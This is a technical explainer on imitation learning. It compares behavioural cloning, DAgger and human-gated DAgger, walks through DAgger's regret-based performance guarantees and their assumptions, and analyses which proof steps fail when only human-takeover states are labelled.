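# Human-gated imitation learning and DAgger's theoretical guarantees

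## What is human-gated imitation, and why might it lose DAgger's guarantees?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task by copying someone who can already do it. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) presents it as a way to automate tasks, such as driving, that people can demonstrate but find hard to program. In human-gated imitation, a person watches a robot work, takes control when it goes wrong and gives it back when the trouble has passed. The robot then trains on what the person did while in control.

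Human-gated imitation learning is derived from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a 2011 algorithm with a proof about how well the trained system would perform. The proof assumes that an expert supplies the right action in every state the system visits while it gathers data, but under human gating, most of those states get no expert action.

### A car that learns to steer

Suppose a car has to follow a road for 20 seconds and makes five steering decisions a second, for a total of 100. This total is the horizon, $T$. At each step the car is in some state $s$, which includes its position, heading and speed, and the shape of the road ahead. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action (here a steering angle) for each state. The expert $\pi^*$ is the human driver whose steering the car should copy, and the learner $\hat\pi$ is the policy in training.

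Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. For this car, let a step off the road cost 1 and a step on the road cost 0, so that the worst possible episode costs 100. The total expected cost of a policy is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\left[C_\pi(s)\right],$$

where $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of the action that $\pi$ takes in state $s$, and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has been driving from the start. The subscript on $d$ matters a good deal in what follows. A different driver brings the car to different places.

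The learner usually has no access to the cost, so it trains on the expert's actions to reduce a surrogate loss $\ell(s,\pi)$, which measures how much the learner and the expert disagree in state $s$. In the simplest case, $\ell$ is 1 when they choose different actions and 0 when they agree. Guarantees in this field therefore compare $J(\hat\pi)$ with $J(\pi^*)$, and they do not require the expert to be good. A learner that perfectly copies a clumsy driver will also drive clumsily.

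### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

The oldest approach is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The expert drives, a recorder stores pairs of states and actions, and the learner fits a policy to the pairs. Dean Pomerleau did this in 1989 at Carnegie Mellon University, where he trained a small neural network to predict his own steering angle from coarse camera images. Formally, cloning looks for

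$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can choose from and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the average distribution of states over an episode that the expert drives. Call the loss that remains $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the learner disagrees with the expert in one out of every hundred states on the expert's own path.

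In ordinary supervised learning, a 1% error rate would be harmless because one wrong prediction has no effect on the next input. But when a learner steers a car, a wrong prediction moves the car away from the middle of its lane. The camera view then no longer resembles the training images, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong as well. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts is called covariate shift.

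Bagnell describes a racing game in which a model trained on expert driving fell off the track three or four times a lap. The model was rich enough, since a linear predictor sufficed for the steering, and it had not overfitted, since its error on held-out data was close to its training error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), who introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found that more laps of expert driving did not help, because the laps were all much alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., their cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data held no example of getting free from one.

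The shift can also enter through the learner's own previous action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car trained on human stops at yellow lights. In the recordings, a driver who braked a moment ago is nearly always braking now, so the car learns to rely on that pattern. When it brakes once by mistake, this reliance leads it to keep braking.

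How bad can this get? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of the horizon, and the DAgger paper restates it: if the learner's loss on the expert's states is $\epsilon$, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound is quadratic because the learner can first go wrong at any of $T$ steps, and the damage can last for the rest of the episode. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step $t$ while the expert drives, so that the $\epsilon_t$ sum to $T\epsilon$ over the episode. As long as the learner has agreed with the expert at every step so far, it is in a state the expert could also have reached, so the probability that its *first* disagreement falls at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the expert's data no longer limit the learner's error, and each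 of the at most $T$ remaining steps can add a loss of 1. Summing $T\epsilon_t$ over all steps gives a bound of $T\cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

For the car, with $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the term $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which corresponds to spending the entire episode off the road, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the term to a single step off the road would require an error rate of one in ten thousand, and if the drive were twice as long, the error rate would have to be four times smaller.

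The bound is an upper limit, and the true cost may be well below it. If a road has a ditch on both sides from which the car cannot climb out, and a learner steers into the ditch with probability 0.01 at every step, its expected time in the ditch is about 37 steps out of 100. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected time would be one step. Ross and colleagues point to a similar gap in a sequence-prediction problem due to Kääriäinen, where a predictor trained on the correct previous output has to use its own previous output when it runs alone. Their formula for that problem gives about 29 expected mistakes at these values of $T$ and $\epsilon$. Both examples grow quadratically in $T$ while $T\epsilon$ is small, so no proof could replace $T^2$ with $T$ for cloning in general.

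In particular cases, though, cloning does much better, and practitioners have often found it adequate. Spencer and colleagues sort the cases by whether the set $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and whether the expert's data cover the states that the learner will reach. If $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, enough data will drive $\epsilon$ to zero and the problem disappears; they found that several popular benchmarks are of this kind. If it does not, the result depends on coverage. When the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$, where $u$, the recoverability constant, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When the learner cannot represent the expert and also reaches states the expert never visits, compounding errors are, according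 to them, inevitable unless the learner can query the expert again.

### Bringing the expert back in

DAgger does exactly that. In the first round the expert drives, as in cloning, and the learner trains on the result. In each later round $i$ the car runs under a mixed policy,

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i,$$

which amounts to a weighted coin toss at every step: with probability $\beta_i$ the expert's action goes to the wheels, otherwise the learner's does. The weight $\beta_i$ has to shrink so that its average over the rounds tends to zero. In the simplest version it drops to zero straight after the first round and the learner drives alone. Whoever is driving, the expert labels *every* state the car visits, so the data of round $i$ are

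$$\mathcal{D}_i=\{(s,\pi^*(s))\}\quad\text{for all states } s \text{ visited under } \pi_i.$$

The algorithm adds $\mathcal{D}_i$ to the data from all earlier rounds, trains the next learner on the combined data, and finally returns the learner that did best in validation.

When the learner drifts towards the verge, the driver turns a steering wheel that may not control the car, and the recorder stores the angle. The next learner then has examples of how to come back from the verge. In the racing game, a learner trained for 15 rounds of one lap each never fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also proved that, given enough rounds, at least one learner in the sequence has a low loss on the states it reaches when it drives, a property that cloning lacks.

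This is an awkward way for a human expert to drive. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) objects that it puts a partly trained learner in control of a real vehicle. The paper also argues that people steer badly when their steering has no effect or takes effect only on some steps, which feels to them like a lag in the controls. Labelling a recording afterwards is also difficult, according to *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), because human motor control depends on timely feedback.

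Their alternative, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, gives the driver uninterrupted control for as long as the driver wants it. The learner drives until the driver judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The driver then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. On the test vehicle, turning the wheel took control and pressing a button gave it back. Kelly and colleagues call the set of states that the driver considers safe the permitted set, $\mathcal{P}$. Nobody writes this set down, and it exists only in the driver's judgement. The gate is the rule that decides who is in control:

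$$g(s_t)=\mathbb{1}[s_t\notin\mathcal{P}],$$

which equals 1 outside the permitted set, where the expert drives, and 0 inside it. The policy that actually moves the car in round $i$ is then

$$\pi_i(s_t)=g(s_t)\,\pi^*(s_t)+(1-g(s_t))\,\hat\pi_i(o_t).$$

The learner receives only an observation $o_t=\mathcal{O}(s_t)$, such as its distance from the lane edges and nearest obstacles, whereas the driver sees the full state. This difference is one reason a learner may be unable to represent the expert exactly, however much data it has.

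With $\xi_i$ standing for all the driving done in round $i$, the data of that round are

$$\mathcal{D}_i=\{(\mathcal{O}(s_t),\pi^*(s_t))\mid g(s_t)=1,\ s_t\in\xi_i\}.$$

The condition $g(s_t)=1$ is the only change from DAgger. If the driver takes over at step 61 of 100 and hands back control after step 72, the round yields 12 labelled states, whereas DAgger would have labelled all 100.

HG-DAgger starts with a dataset of ordinary demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}_{BC}$ (10,000 labels in the driving experiments), and adds data from human takeovers in each later round. Kelly and colleagues chose this start because an untrained learner would wander into places that no trained one would visit. The demonstrations are meant to teach the normal path, and the takeovers the way back to it. The driving results favoured HG-DAgger over both cloning and DAgger, but the paper has no theorem to support them.

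Robotics groups have largely kept the scheme. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), which studies a clothes-folding robot, an operator sets a binary gate, and the system stores corrections only while the operator is in control. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), on desktop manipulation, applies the same filter and also requires that the episode succeeded. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), on shared learning across 96 robots, stores successful episodes whole and marks who supplied each action. However, it uses only stretches in which a person supplied every action as training targets, and it excludes the first few candidate stretches of each takeover.

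The three methods differ as follows, with the last column taken from the 100-step drive above.

| Method | Who is in control during data collection | Which states receive an expert label | Labels from 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | The expert throughout | All of them, but only on the expert's own path | 100 |
| DAgger | After round one, the learner, or a coin toss between learner and expert | All of them, whoever is driving | 100 |
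| HG-DAgger | The learner, except during takeovers | Only those inside takeovers, on top of the initial demonstrations | 12 |

The last figure tends to fall during training. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned in their final round because the learner had stopped getting into trouble, and *DeMaVLA* also uses the falling intervention rate as a sign that more collection may be unnecessary. So the share of visited states without a label grows as the learner improves. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) observe in *MILE* that such methods usually discard any information in the person's decision not to intervene.

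The driver may not have intervened at step 30 because the learner steered just as the driver would have, because it did something different that happened to be harmless, or because the driver was slow to notice a real mistake. These cases don't need to be distinguished in DAgger's proof, because DAgger records the expert's action at every step, so the loss can be measured there. With a human gate, nobody measures the loss at steps where the driver doesn't intervene. It is unclear whether a proof that needs labels on all visited states still implies anything about the learner when most of those states have none.

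## What exactly does DAgger guarantee, and what does its proof assume?

DAgger's main guarantee is Theorem 3.2 of Ross and colleagues. If training runs for enough rounds, at least one learner $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1).$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, $u$ is the recoverability constant, and $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy in $\Pi$ on the states visited across all rounds. The $O(1)$ term does not grow with the horizon. This bound has $uT$ where the bound for cloning has $T^2$. The proof first shows that some learner has a low loss on the states it reaches by itself, then converts that loss into task cost.

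### The schedule for expert driving

In each round $i$ of DAgger, the car drives under the mixed policy $\pi_i$, the expert labels every state it visits, and $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ trains on the data $\mathcal{D}$ pooled from all rounds so far. The expert's weight $\beta_i$ is 1 in the first round, then either drops to zero or shrinks geometrically as $\beta_i=r^{\,i-1}$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1.

Letting the expert drive some of the time after the first round can help because early learners have seen few examples and wander into states that a better learner would never reach, where labels are of little use. Ross and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average distance travelled was 2,980 when $\beta$ dropped to zero right after the first round and 3,030 with $r=0.5$. With $r=0.9$, learning was slower, and the player was still improving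 after 20 rounds. They suggest that when the expert never stepped in, Mario spent much of the early rounds stuck in one place, which filled the dataset with near-identical states. However, the difference between 2,980 and 3,030 is small, and $r=0.5$ was the best of nine values they tried.

The proof relies on the coin toss having the same probability $\beta_i$ in every state, whether the car is in the middle of the lane or about to leave the road.

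### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test data come from one fixed distribution. DAgger breaks this assumption because each new learner brings the car to different states. Ross and colleagues therefore turned to online learning, which Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) describes as minimising regret under worst-case assumptions. In each round, the algorithm commits to a choice and then receives a loss function, which may be quite unlike the earlier ones.

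A round of DAgger fits this pattern. The choice is the learner $\hat\pi_i$, and the loss function is

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right],$$

the surrogate loss of a policy $\pi$ on the states that the car visited in round $i$. The policy $\pi_i$ decides which states count, while $\pi$ can be any policy in $\Pi$, including one that has never driven. Since the expert has labelled each visited state, one can work out how often any such policy would have disagreed with the expert there, without another drive.

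The average regret over $N$ rounds is

$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

The subtracted term is $\epsilon_N$, the loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight, which is a single policy chosen using the data from all $N$ rounds. An algorithm has no regret if $\gamma_N$ tends to zero as $N$ grows. A no-regret algorithm can still have high loss if every policy in $\Pi$ fits the labels badly, because regret only measures the learners' loss relative to that of the best fixed policy.

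Follow-the-Leader is the most obvious strategy for an online learning problem. In each round it picks whatever would have done best so far:

$$\hat\pi_{i+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\ell_j(\pi).$$

If every round contributes the same number of labelled states, this sum is proportional to the training loss on the aggregated dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Minimising that loss is therefore following the leader, which is why regret theory applies to DAgger. Training only on the latest round's data would not be following the leader.

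Follow-the-Leader does not always have low regret. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) motivates more stable methods with a counterexample in which the learner chooses a number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ each round. The loss is $x/2$ in the first round and then alternates between $-x$ and $x$. After the first round, Follow-the-Leader chooses $x=-1$ and loses 1 because the next loss is $-x$. It then switches to $x=1$ and loses 1 again, and it keeps alternating this way. Always choosing $x=0$ would give zero loss, so the average regret stays close to 1 however long the sequence runs.

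This cannot happen if each loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola. The minimum of the summed loss is then well defined and moves less and less as rounds accumulate. For losses with curvature at least $\alpha$ and slope at most $G$, Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give the bound

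$$\gamma_N\le\frac{G^2}{2\alpha}\cdot\frac{\ln N+1}{N}.$$

If the algorithm could use $\hat\pi_{n+1}$ in round $n$, before seeing that round's loss, its regret would be zero or less. All the regret therefore comes from being one round behind. After $n$ rounds the summed loss has curvature at least $n\alpha$, so this lag adds at most $G^2/(2\alpha n)$ to the regret in round $n$. Summing $1/n$ over $N$ rounds gives the logarithm. *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) has a bound of the same form with a constant four times larger.

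DAgger's guarantee also holds for any other no-regret algorithm, and Bagnell's pseudocode marks the retraining step as the place where one could be substituted.

### From the mixed policy's states to the learner's own

Low regret is a statement about the states that the *mixed* policy visited, with the expert at the wheel some of the time. After training, the learner drives alone. Lemma 4.1 of Ross and colleagues limits how far apart the two sets of states can be:

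$$\lVert d_{\pi_i}-d_{\hat\pi_i}\rVert_1\le 2T\beta_i.$$

The left-hand side is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of being in a state, summed over all states. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no state in common.

To prove the lemma, consider the $T$ coin tosses of an episode. With probability $(1-\beta_i)^T$ none of them picks the expert, and the learner drives from start to finish. Because the coin ignores the state, these episodes visit exactly the states that the learner would visit alone. Let $d$ be the distribution of states in the remaining episodes. Then

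$$d_{\pi_i}=(1-\beta_i)^T d_{\hat\pi_i}+\left(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\right)d,$$

so the two distributions can differ only through the episodes in which the expert acted at least once. Those have a total probability of at most $T\beta_i$, and no two distributions are more than 2 apart, which gives $2T\beta_i$.

For the 100-step drive with $r=0.5$, the lemma's bound is uninformative for the first seven rounds, since $\beta_7=1/64$ and $2T\beta_7$ is about 3. By round 11 the bound has fallen to about 0.2. Ross and colleagues write $n_\beta$ for the last round in which $\beta_i$ exceeds $1/T$, so here $n_\beta=7$.

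Suppose that the loss never exceeds $\ell_{\max}$. Moving from the mixed policy's states to the learner's own then raises the loss of round $i$ by at most $2\ell_{\max}\min(1,T\beta_i)$, and the main argument takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{i}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\right]
&\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)\right]\\
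&\le\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta+T\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^{N}\beta_i\Big]\\
&=\epsilon_N+\gamma_N+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta+T\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^{N}\beta_i\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

This is Theorem 4.1. The first inequality holds because the best learner in a sequence is at least as good as the average one. The second line follows from Lemma 4.1, and the last line follows from the definition of regret.

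The three terms at the end behave differently as training goes on. The loss in hindsight, $\epsilon_N$, depends on the policy class and the states the car visited, and extra rounds do not in general reduce it. The regret $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly like $1/N$ when the loss is strongly convex. The last term comes from letting the expert drive. Rounds up to $n_\beta$ count in full, later ones count in proportion to $\beta_i$, and dividing by $N$ makes the term shrink over time. With $T=100$, the square bracket comes to about 8.6 for $r=0.5$, and to 1 if $\beta$ drops to zero after the first round.

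With on the order of $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret and the term due to expert driving are both of order $1/T$. At least one of the learned policies therefore has a loss of at most $\epsilon_N+O(1/T)$ on the states it visits (Theorem 3.1).

### From imitation loss to cost

A low loss means that the learner rarely disagrees with the expert, but the purpose of the car is to stay on the road. The link between the two is the recoverability constant. Let $Q^{\pi^*}_{k}(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the next $k$ steps if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert drives from then on, and let $Q^{\pi^*}_{k}(s,\pi^*)$ be the same cost when the expert chooses the first action as well. Then $u$ is a number such that

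$$Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a)-Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*)\le u$$

for every action $a$, every step $t$ and every state $s$ that the learner can reach at that step. With $u=10$, a single wrong turn of the wheel, followed at once by expert driving, never adds more than ten steps off the road.

Theorem 2.2 states that a policy $\pi$ whose loss on its *own* states is $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon.$$

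The proof uses a series of hybrid drivers. In hybrid $t$, the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the expert drives for the rest, so hybrid 0 is the expert and hybrid $T$ is the learner. Hybrids $t-1$ and $t$ differ only in who acts at step $t$. If the learner and expert would choose the same action there, the two hybrids have the same cost. Otherwise, the cost rises by at most $u$. The expected cost therefore rises by at most $u$ times the probability that the learner and expert disagree at step $t$, in a state the learner reached by itself. Summing over the $T$ steps shows that the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$.

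This requires $\ell$ to be at least 1 whenever the two actions differ. A continuous steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, so the bound is meaningful only if the car's steering angles are discrete. If the surrogate loss is itself an upper bound on the task cost, Theorem 3.1 instead gives $J(\hat\pi)\le T\epsilon_N+O(1)$ directly, without $u$.

Take $T=100$, $u=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. The extra cost is at most $10\times100\times0.01=10$ steps off the road, against 100 for cloning.

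This comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because the two values of $\epsilon$ are losses on different states. Cloning's loss is measured only on the expert's own path, while $\epsilon_N$ also covers the verge, the wrong lane and other places early learners took the car. It may be harder for one policy to fit all these states. With $u=10$, however, DAgger's bound stays better until $\epsilon_N$ is ten times cloning's loss.

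The factor $uT$ also multiplies the regret and the penalty for expert driving, so Theorem 3.2 requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, about 1,000 here before constants and logarithms. The table shows the effect for the car, assuming $\beta$ drops to zero after round one, $\epsilon_N$ stays at 0.01, and the unknown constants $G^2/2\alpha$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are both 1.

| Rounds $N$ | From $\epsilon_N$ | From regret | From expert driving | Bound on extra cost |
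|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 310 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7.9 | 2 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 11.2 |

An episode's total cost can't exceed 100, so with 20 rounds the bound guarantees nothing. Yet Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments, and in the racing game the learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds. The theorem identifies what the final performance depends on, but it greatly overstates how many rounds of training are needed.

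### With finitely many episodes

So far each $\ell_i$ has been an exact expectation, which would take infinitely many episodes per round. Suppose instead that the car drives $m$ episodes in each round, and let $\hat\epsilon_N$ be the loss of the best fixed policy on the states actually recorded. Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, some learner in the sequence has a loss on its own states of at most

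$$\hat\epsilon_N+\gamma_N+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta+T\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^{N}\beta_i\Big]+\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\eta)}{mN}}.$$

The new square-root term accounts for the random difference between observed and expected loss. The episodes are not independent, because each learner depends on earlier rounds, so the usual bounds for independent samples do not apply. But the learner of round $i$ is fixed before its episodes start, so the gap between its expected and observed loss is zero on average, whatever happened earlier. The running sum of these gaps is therefore a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds how far from zero it is likely to be.

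Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 convert this into a number of rounds when $m$ is a constant. Reaching a loss within $O(1/T)$ of $\hat\epsilon_N$ takes on the order of $T^2\ln(1/\eta)$ rounds, and reaching a cost at most $uT\hat\epsilon_N+O(1)$ above the expert's takes on the order of $u^2T^2\ln(1/\eta)$. For the car, with $\eta=0.05$, keeping the sampling error below one step off the road takes about six million episodes, or nearly four years of continuous driving. Ross and colleagues expect that making fuller use of strong convexity in the analysis could reduce the number of rounds in Theorem 3.3 to order $T$, ignoring logarithms.

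The theorem does not determine how large $\hat\epsilon_N$ will be, even with unlimited driving. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) accordingly describes DAgger's bounds as resting on no-regret learning and the loss achievable at visited states, not as guaranteeing performance with finite data. According to Bagnell, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve with error below $\epsilon$, or some round produces a policy that matches the teacher with only about $T\epsilon$ error over the full horizon.

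### What the theorem does not cover

Because the proof compares the best learner with the average one, its guarantee covers some policy in the sequence, or one drawn at random from the sequence at the start of an episode, but not the last one in particular. In practice people often keep the last learner anyway. Bagnell calls this the simplest choice and often sufficient, and it seems natural that the learner with the most data should be the best.

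Cheng and Boots show that the policies can get worse from round to round. They analyse AggreVaTe, a generalisation of DAgger that trains on the expert's estimated future cost and not just on the expert's action. In their two-step example, the system starts at 0 and the policy is a single number $x$, used as the action at both steps. The first action moves the system to $\theta x$. The cost is the squared gap between the second action and the new state, and the expert always picks the action equal to the state. The perfect policy is $x=0$, but if $\theta=10$ and training starts from $x=1$, the next three policies are 10, 55 and 220. Each round, the learner fits all the states seen so far, and the resulting policy moves the system further away. The guarantee still holds but tells us little, because the states lie so far apart that $\epsilon_N$ is enormous, even though the policy class contains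 a perfect policy.

When $\theta<1$, the same procedure converges to $x=0$. More generally, Cheng and Boots define $\theta$ as the sensitivity of the training signal to changes in the policy that collects the data, divided by the curvature $\alpha$. They prove that the last policy converges whenever $\theta<1$. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) recasts this result for DAgger by comparing each learner with the best policy for its own round, and shows that the average gap tends to zero under the same condition.

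If $\theta$ is above 1, letting the expert permanently drive a share of the steps would restore stability, but that share can be impractically large. For $\theta=2$ and $T=100$, their formula requires the expert to drive more than 99.3% of the steps. Adding a fixed portion of the expert's own demonstrations to the loss works better, but multiplies the error by a constant factor.

The regret bound does not cover neural networks, because it needs a strongly convex loss and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. The racing-game learner fit the theory because it was a linear model with a squared loss and a regularisation term. Bagnell says that formal results exist only for settings where no-regret algorithms are known, such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes, but that DAgger has worked remarkably well outside them.

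If a driver labels without controlling the car, they may steer differently than they would when actually driving. DAgger's bound then holds relative to the steering in the labels, and $u$ measures how well that steering recovers from mistakes.

**Unrecoverable errors.** On the road with a ditch on both sides, one wrong action at the start can ruin the entire episode, so $u=T=100$ and DAgger's bound is $T^2\epsilon$, the same as cloning's. Spencer and colleagues construct small problems where the expert needs $k$ steps to recover and DAgger can achieve an extra cost of order $kT\epsilon$, and others where recovery is impossible and every algorithm can incur $T^2\epsilon$.

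Later papers use the same constant under other names. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) calls it $\mu$ and questions how large the gap between DAgger and cloning is. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) calls it $H$ and proves an upper bound of order $\epsilon HT$ for a family of methods that includes DAgger. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that $\mu$ can be arbitrarily large, in which case DAgger's bound reduces to cloning's.

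### The assumptions

Given a no-regret learning algorithm, the guarantee rests on five assumptions about the data and the task.

1. Every visited state is labelled. Without a label in each state that the car visits during training, one cannot compute $\ell_i$, and retraining on $\mathcal{D}$ is no longer Follow-the-Leader on the losses in the proof.
2. Expert control fades by schedule. The weight $\beta_i$ depends on the round and not on the state, and its average tends to zero. Lemma 4.1 uses the independence from the state, and Theorem 4.1 uses the fading.
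3. Labels are the expert's true choice. The recorded action is the one that $\pi^*$ would take in that state if it were in control, since $\pi^*$ is also the policy that takes over in the definition of $u$.
4. The policy class can fit the labels. Some single policy in $\Pi$ has a low loss on the pooled states of all rounds, which makes $\epsilon_N$ small.
5. Errors are recoverable. The constant $u$ is much smaller than $T$.

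## Which steps of the proof fail when only takeover states are labelled?

Human gating breaks one step of DAgger's proof and weakens another. The learner still has low regret, but only on the loss in takeover states. The proof also needs the loss in the other states the car visits, which nobody measures. The step from assisted driving to the learner's own driving still holds, but the error it adds now depends on how often the person takes over, which nobody sets in advance. Theorem 2.2, which shows that a low loss on the learner's own states implies a low cost, still holds because it concerns only the learner.

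The derivation below adds a human gate to Ross and colleagues' proof and otherwise follows their steps. It is elementary and does not come from a published paper.

### Splitting the loss at the gate

In round $i$ the learner $\hat\pi_i$ drives and a person watches. The gate $g_t$ is 1 when the person is in control at step $t$. It may depend on anything that has happened in the episode so far, and not just on the current state, since a driver who has taken over usually keeps control until the car is safe again. DAgger's loss for the round is an average over all $T$ steps, so it splits into two parts:

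$$\ell_i(\pi)=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[g_t\,\ell(s_t,\pi)\right]}_{\text{gated loss }\ell^g_i(\pi)}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[(1-g_t)\,\ell(s_t,\pi)\right]}_{\text{unseen loss }h_i(\pi)}.$$

Let $h_i$ denote $h_i(\hat\pi_i)$, the unseen loss of the learner that drove in that round. DAgger's expert labels the states in both sums, but under human gating only the states in the gated loss have labels. In the earlier 100-step drive, those were the 12 takeover states.

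The unseen loss can be large on a drive that looks fine. The gate of Kelly and colleagues depends on whether the car is in a safe state, not on whether the driver would have steered the same way. Suppose the learner weaves gently inside its lane, and the driver would have chosen a different angle at 60 of the 100 steps. The driver sees no reason to step in, so the gated loss is 0 while the unseen loss is 0.6. The weaving may be harmless, but the surrogate loss counts harmless and harmful disagreements equally, and the proof relies on the surrogate loss.

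### The regret step survives, on a smaller loss

Retraining on the aggregated takeover data is still Follow-the-Leader, now on the sequence $\ell^g_1,\ell^g_2,\dots$ The average regret on these losses is

$$\gamma^g_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell^g_i(\hat\pi_i)-\epsilon^g_N,\qquad \epsilon^g_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell^g_i(\pi),$$

so $\epsilon^g_N$ is the gated loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

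The regret bound for Follow-the-Leader does not require the person's gate to be a fixed rule. A driver who has come to trust the car steps in later than before, and a colleague on the next shift may be more nervous. Ross and colleagues allow the losses to vary "in an unknown or even adversarial fashion", and the bound holds for every sequence of losses that meets its conditions on curvature and slope.

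The gate also does little harm to those conditions. It multiplies the loss in each state by 0 or 1, and a sum of convex losses stays convex when some of them drop out. Let $\rho_i$ be the expected share of steps in round $i$ that the person drives. If the loss in every state has curvature at least $\alpha$ and slope at most $G$, the gated loss has curvature at least $\rho_i\alpha$ and slope at most $\rho_iG$, and the standard argument gives

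$$\gamma^g_N\le\frac{G^2}{2\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\rho_i^2}{\rho_1+\dots+\rho_i}.$$

If we count the initial demonstrations as a first round in which the expert drives throughout, $\rho_1=1$. The sum is then at most $1+\ln N$, and the regret bound is no worse than DAgger's.

As in DAgger, low regret doesn't guarantee a low loss. If one driver passes obstacles on the left and another on the right, $\epsilon^g_N$ stays high.

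The definitions of $\epsilon^g_N$ and $\gamma^g_N$ above fit a protocol with the same number of episodes in every round. Kelly and colleagues instead aimed for 2,000 new expert labels per round, so a round with rare takeovers ran longer and carried the same weight in training as a round with frequent ones. Training then follows the leader on the average loss per takeover step, $\ell^g_i/\rho_i$. Since $\rho_i$ is at most 1, this average is never smaller than the gated loss, so the inequality derived below still holds if both terms are computed from it, though the terms become larger. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves the no-regret result for human-gated imitation in this per-takeover form.

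### How far takeovers move the states

DAgger's proof next compares the distribution of states visited during assisted driving, $d_{\pi_i}$, with the distribution the learner visits when driving alone, $d_{\hat\pi_i}$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an episode in round $i$ contains at least one takeover.

Imagine running every episode of the round a second time, with the same starting state and the same chance events, but with nobody there to take over. An episode that had no takeover unfolds exactly as before. An episode that had one is the same up to the moment when the person stepped in, and may go anywhere after that. Let $d^0$ be the distribution of states in the episodes without a takeover. For the other episodes, let $d^+$ be the distribution with the person's help and $d^-$ the distribution without it. Then

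$$d_{\pi_i}=(1-p_i)\,d^0+p_i\,d^+,\qquad d_{\hat\pi_i}=(1-p_i)\,d^0+p_i\,d^-,$$

and subtracting gives

$$\lVert d_{\pi_i}-d_{\hat\pi_i}\rVert_1=p_i\lVert d^+-d^-\rVert_1\le 2p_i.$$

Lemma 4.1 is the special case in which the expert controls each step with probability $\beta_i$, independently of everything else. Then $p_i=1-(1-\beta_i)^T$, which is at most $T\beta_i$, and the bound becomes the lemma's $2T\beta_i$.

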